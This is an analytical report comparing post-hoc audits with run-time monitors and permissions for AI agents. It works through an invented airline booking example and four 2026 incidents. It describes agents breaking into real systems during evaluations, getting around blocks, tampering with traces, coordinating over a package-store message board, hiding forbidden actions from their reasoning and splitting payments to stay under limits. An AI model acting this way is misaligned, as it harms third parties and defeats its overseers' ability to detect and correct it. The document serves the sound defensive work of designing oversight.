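A developer can act on audit findings without rewarding the model for a clean scan. The airline does need to act, because customers will keep losing seats if it never uses its findings. It can correct the way its tool presents fares. It can also train on a direct comparison between the fare class in the database and the one in the agent's message, which the agent cannot satisfy by hiding its reasoning.

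If the airline does train against a scanner, it should keep a second scanner, one that checks for different signs, out of training. If the first scanner then raises fewer flags but the second does not, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first scanner rather than to describe fares correctly.

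## What review after the fact can and cannot prevent

Judging a trace, finding the faulty step, storing a lesson and retraining the agent all happen after a run has finished. An airline that does all of this well will cancel the wrong booking less often next month, but the customer in the invented run has still lost a seat.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on post-hoc audits has three premises:

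1. A post-hoc audit begins after the run has ended.
2. Agents do some of their harm during the run.
3. Nobody can undo some of that harm.

If all three are true, an audit cannot stop the first irreversible act that a new fault causes. It can only repair reversible harm and keep the fault from causing further harm.

The first premise is true by definition, but it matters more for short runs than for long ones. The airline run takes minutes, whereas in the Hugging Face attack, many agents were still attacking the company days after they had found the string they needed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff who read the first day of such a trace while the agent is still working can stop the agent, so their reading is a run-time check.

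The second premise holds for the airline run because the agent cancels booking B at step 6 and pays out $480 at step 7. It would be false in a simulation, where no customer loses anything. An airline can therefore prevent some first harms by auditing test runs before it releases an agent. If the agent misreads a fare in one run out of 500, 1,000 simulated runs have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one misreading. But this works only if the test runs are harmless. In all four incidents compared below, agents reached real systems during runs that their operators had started only to train or test a model.

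Whether the third premise holds depends on how much time has passed as well as on what the agent did. Airline staff can reinstate B until somebody else buys the seat. If the chance of that is 20% a day, there is an 80% chance that the seat is still free after one day, but only a 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% chance after a week. A daily audit would therefore usually be soon enough to recover the seat, while a weekly one usually would not. Other harm is irreversible immediately, such as when an agent sends a customer's passport details to a stranger.

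Audits probably also prevent harm by deterring the people who deploy agents, just as employees who expect an inspection tend to follow the rules. The evidence on whether audits deter the agents themselves is discouraging. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to read their traces, and some responded by trying to tamper with the traces.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a new fault harms one run a day. The airline reviews its traces every *I* days and needs *F* days to repair a fault once it has found one. If the fault harms *r* runs a day, the number of harmful runs before the repair is at most

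*r*(*I* + *F*)

With a weekly review and two days for the repair, that is nine runs. With a daily review it is three.

A run-time check that stops 90% of the harmful runs lets through an average of 0.1 a day, or 0.9 in nine days. But the check doesn't repair the fault, so the harm continues until someone does. The table compares the options, using the longest possible delay for each review.

| Arrangement | Harmful runs after 9 days | After 30 days | After a year |
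|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly review | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Daily review | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run-time check alone | 0.9 | 3 | 36.5 |
| Run-time check and weekly review | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After 90 days, the check alone has let through as many harmful runs as the weekly review alone. Using both works best, provided the check records the attempts it blocks. Otherwise the check hides the fault from the reviewers, who would see only one harmful run in ten.

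The averages also leave out the chance that at least one harmful run gets past the check within nine days, which is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. That risk may be tolerable when the harm is a $480 refund, but not when it could ruin the company.

The example assumes that reviewers recognise the fault the first time they see it. If they recognise only half of the harmful runs, daily review takes two days on average to find the fault, and the expected harm rises from three runs to four. The expected harm under weekly review hardly changes, because each review covers seven harmful runs and reviewers miss all seven less than 1% of the time.

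The assumption of one harmful run a day is less realistic, because agents can work in parallel and act quickly. OpenAI reports that its agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers, so even a daily review could have come too late.

### Four incidents in 2026

In the Medicare case, an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits the unauthorised access and apologises for its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare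 breach* (2026) gives the exact times, taken from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models had to find a hidden string on a simulated network. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

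| | First known act | Discovery by the operator | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 (June 18 in UTC) | By August 12 | Services Australia was securing the portal by September 14 | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Alert on July 19, link to the attack on July 20 | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13; OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19 | July 20 |
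| AISI's test | July 25 | Alert on July 28 | Within an hour of the alert | GitHub, before AISI published its report |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | July 24 | Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 | July 27 |

OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare access and the three evaluation breaches by rereading old traces. The other two discoveries began with security alerts. Hugging Face had already detected the attack itself, and OpenAI's alert concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems. At AISI, staff reread the full set of runs only after the alert.

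AISI's one-hour delay is much shorter than the others, but it is counted from the alert, which came three days after the first act. AISI writes that general monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact" and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The Medicare notice took 83 days. OpenAI's security team had documented the access after 54 days, and the email to Services Australia was sent 29 days later, so faster reading of the records would have removed only part of the delay. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

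Anthropic started its review of 141,006 runs on July 23 and had identified all three incidents a day later. Most of the delay came before the review, which Anthropic began only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's review of earlier runs was also a response to that attack. If Anthropic had run the same search every week, it could have found the first breach at least eleven weeks earlier.

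Searching finished runs would have been too slow to prevent the harm in one of Anthropic's cases. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

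Rereading finds what live checks have missed, so its discoveries are bound to be older. The long delays in the two cases it found therefore do not show that it is a poor method. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account hadn't noticed anything either. Without rereading, these victims would probably have received no notice at all. The comparison also leaves out any incident that nobody has discovered yet.

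### Would live monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads the agents' written reasoning and actions as they work. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10, more than nine days before the alert that actually started the response.

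The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, so the main problem was that it did not run them on these evaluations.

When OpenAI reread its old runs, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour. A monitor will look better than it is when tested on the incident that shaped it. OpenAI also publishes no false-alarm rate for the system. It is also unclear how well such monitoring would work on agents that write less. In AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of the cases.

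The more serious problem is that an alert does not stop a run by itself. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 19, responders did stop the runs, but more than five hours after the alert:

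| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the July 19 alert had counted as severe, such a rule would have stopped the runs at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule also reverses the burden of proof, which probably matters more than the time limit. On June 27, nobody had to show that the activity was harmless before letting it continue.

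### What run-time checks add

Several measures can prevent harm during a run, and the airline could use any of them.

| Measure | What it would do in the airline run | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The cancellation tool refuses B because of its fare class | Nobody has written the rule into the tool |
| Approval | An employee sees the fare class and rejects the cancellation | The approver sees only the agent's description |
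| Isolation | The agent works on a copy of the booking system | The agent has to serve real customers |
| Undo | The airline holds the seat and the refund for a day | Nobody looks at the run within that day |
| Live alert | Staff receive a message at step 6 | The refund follows within seconds |

A permission is the most reliable of these when a program can test the condition, because it does not depend on anyone's attention. But it has to be narrow. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package store so that they could install software, and in May the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any vulnerability.

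How well approval works as a safeguard depends on who the approver is and what they know. The customer approved the cancellation at step 5 based on false information. In AISI's incident, the human maintainer of an open-source project examined the agent's malicious code and rejected it, even though the agent had created fake identities to argue for it. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it doubted it was allowed to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation.

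Isolation failed at both companies for different reasons. Anthropic's evaluation had an open connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about, while OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in the package store. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a single flaw is not enough for an agent to escape. Testing the connection before each evaluation would have prevented the failure at Anthropic.

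If an action can be undone for a set period, the third premise of the original argument is false during that period. If the airline kept every cancelled seat off sale for 24 hours and reviewed its runs more often than that, a post-hoc audit could prevent the loss of the seat. Reviewers would only have to find the run and reverse the cancellation in that time, and could repair the fault later. The drawback is that legitimate cancellations would also take a day to free a seat.

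Developers can also use a model as the approver. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, an "auto-review" model reads each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs, and blocks risky calls or asks the user. When OpenAI applied auto-review to some stored runs from the Hugging Face attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

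None of the four incidents involved the full set of safeguards that the developers use in their public products. In the cybersecurity tests, evaluators had disabled some on purpose, because they can't measure what a model is able to do if a filter keeps blocking it. This is a good reason to switch off the filters, but not to remove limits on where the model's actions can have effects. An evaluator can let an agent try any attack and still confine it to a closed network with live alerts.

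### What a check misses during a run

A run-time check can use only the part of the trace recorded so far. In the airline run, there is nothing for it to flag after step 3. The misreading at step 4 may not appear in any text. At step 5 the agent calls B refundable, which contradicts the database, and the check can intervene until the customer answers.

This makes the usual detection rates misleading for early warning, because they include flags raised after the harm. The filter by Zhang and colleagues, for example, flags a run after one malicious action or three suspicious ones. If the wrong cancellation was the first of three suspicious actions, the flag is correct but too late. A test of early warning should count only flags raised before the harmful action and report how many steps remained before it.

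Checking after every step also causes more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless run of eight steps has a 0.8% chance of being interrupted, but a harmless run of 400 steps has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%. If each check takes three seconds, the checks add 20 minutes to the longer run.

Some violations are visible only across a sequence of steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a package installation, a password lookup and an outgoing request can each look ordinary but together form a breach. This is commentary rather than a measured result, but the Hugging Face attack fits it. The agent that found exposed passwords was often not the one that used them. On July 19, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. Reviewing only the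 later agents' runs could not have shown where the keys came from.

The airline could face a simpler version of this problem. Suppose refunds above $400 need a supervisor's approval, and the agent pays the $480 as two refunds of $240 in separate runs. Each run complies with the limit, so finding the violation requires adding up the refunds for the booking. A reviewer could do this, and so could a run-time check with access to the payment history.

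Other rules can't be judged until the run ends. Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens. "Never cancel a basic economy booking without a valid reason" is a safety property, and a check can enforce it at step 6. "Tell the customer about any refund" is a liveness property. If the agent has not mentioned the refund by step 7, it may still do so at step 8, so a check can't confirm a violation until the run is over.

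A check is even less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If it blocks 90% of attempts and the agent tries five different ways, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, assuming the attempts are independent. The Medicare portal's own defences seem to have failed this way. Jose and Thomas report that Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the portal had returned blocks and the agent "found a way around". A check should therefore stop the whole run after a few blocked attempts, not just refuse each one.

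Whether interruptions are worth their cost depends on the harm. Suppose the airline has 1,000 runs a day, each with two actions that change a booking or pay money, and one run a day is harmful. A check that stops 90% of harmful runs and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless actions would cause about 20 needless interruptions a day. If each takes $5 of staff time, the airline would spend $100 a day to prevent an average of $432 in wrong refunds (0.9 × $480 per harmful run). The check pays for itself as long as a harmful run costs more than about $111. For free seat changes, which staff can easily reverse, the airline would do better to rely on review.

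### What review can do that a run-time check cannot

An auditor can use evidence that did not exist during the run. For the airline run, this includes the customer's complaint, the final state of both bookings, and other runs where the agent misread the same field. A single misreading looks like bad luck, but 30 suggest that the tool presents the fare badly. A run-time check would block each of the 30 cancellations without revealing the common cause, unless somebody reviewed what it had blocked.

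In Anthropic's breaches, four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model obtained credentials in that organisation's systems and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. If the four runs took place one after another, a review after the first could have prevented the other three.

Review also makes it possible to tell the people affected what happened and, only while the traces still exist, to correct a first account that was wrong. Information Age reports that OpenAI told Services Australia in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed credentials, internal files and aggregate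 statistics. OpenAI had also identified activity at three more Australian agencies. An organisation that relied on the first email might have left stolen passwords in use.

Finally, stored traces are the best material for testing run-time checks. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Collect runs with known harm and mark the first harmful action in each.
2. Give the check each trace one step at a time, with nothing from later steps.
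3. Record whether it objects before the marked action.
4. Do the same with harmless runs and count the interruptions.

In the airline run, a check passes this test if it flags the message at step 5 or the cancellation call at step 6 before the call takes effect. Flagging only the refund would save the $480 but not the seat.

Such tests need more harmful runs than most organisations have. A check that stopped all six of Anthropic's harmful runs could still miss up to 39% of similar ones, since a check with that miss rate would stop all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after the check blocked it. To find out, evaluators have to let the agent continue in a closed environment and read the new traces to see what it tried next.
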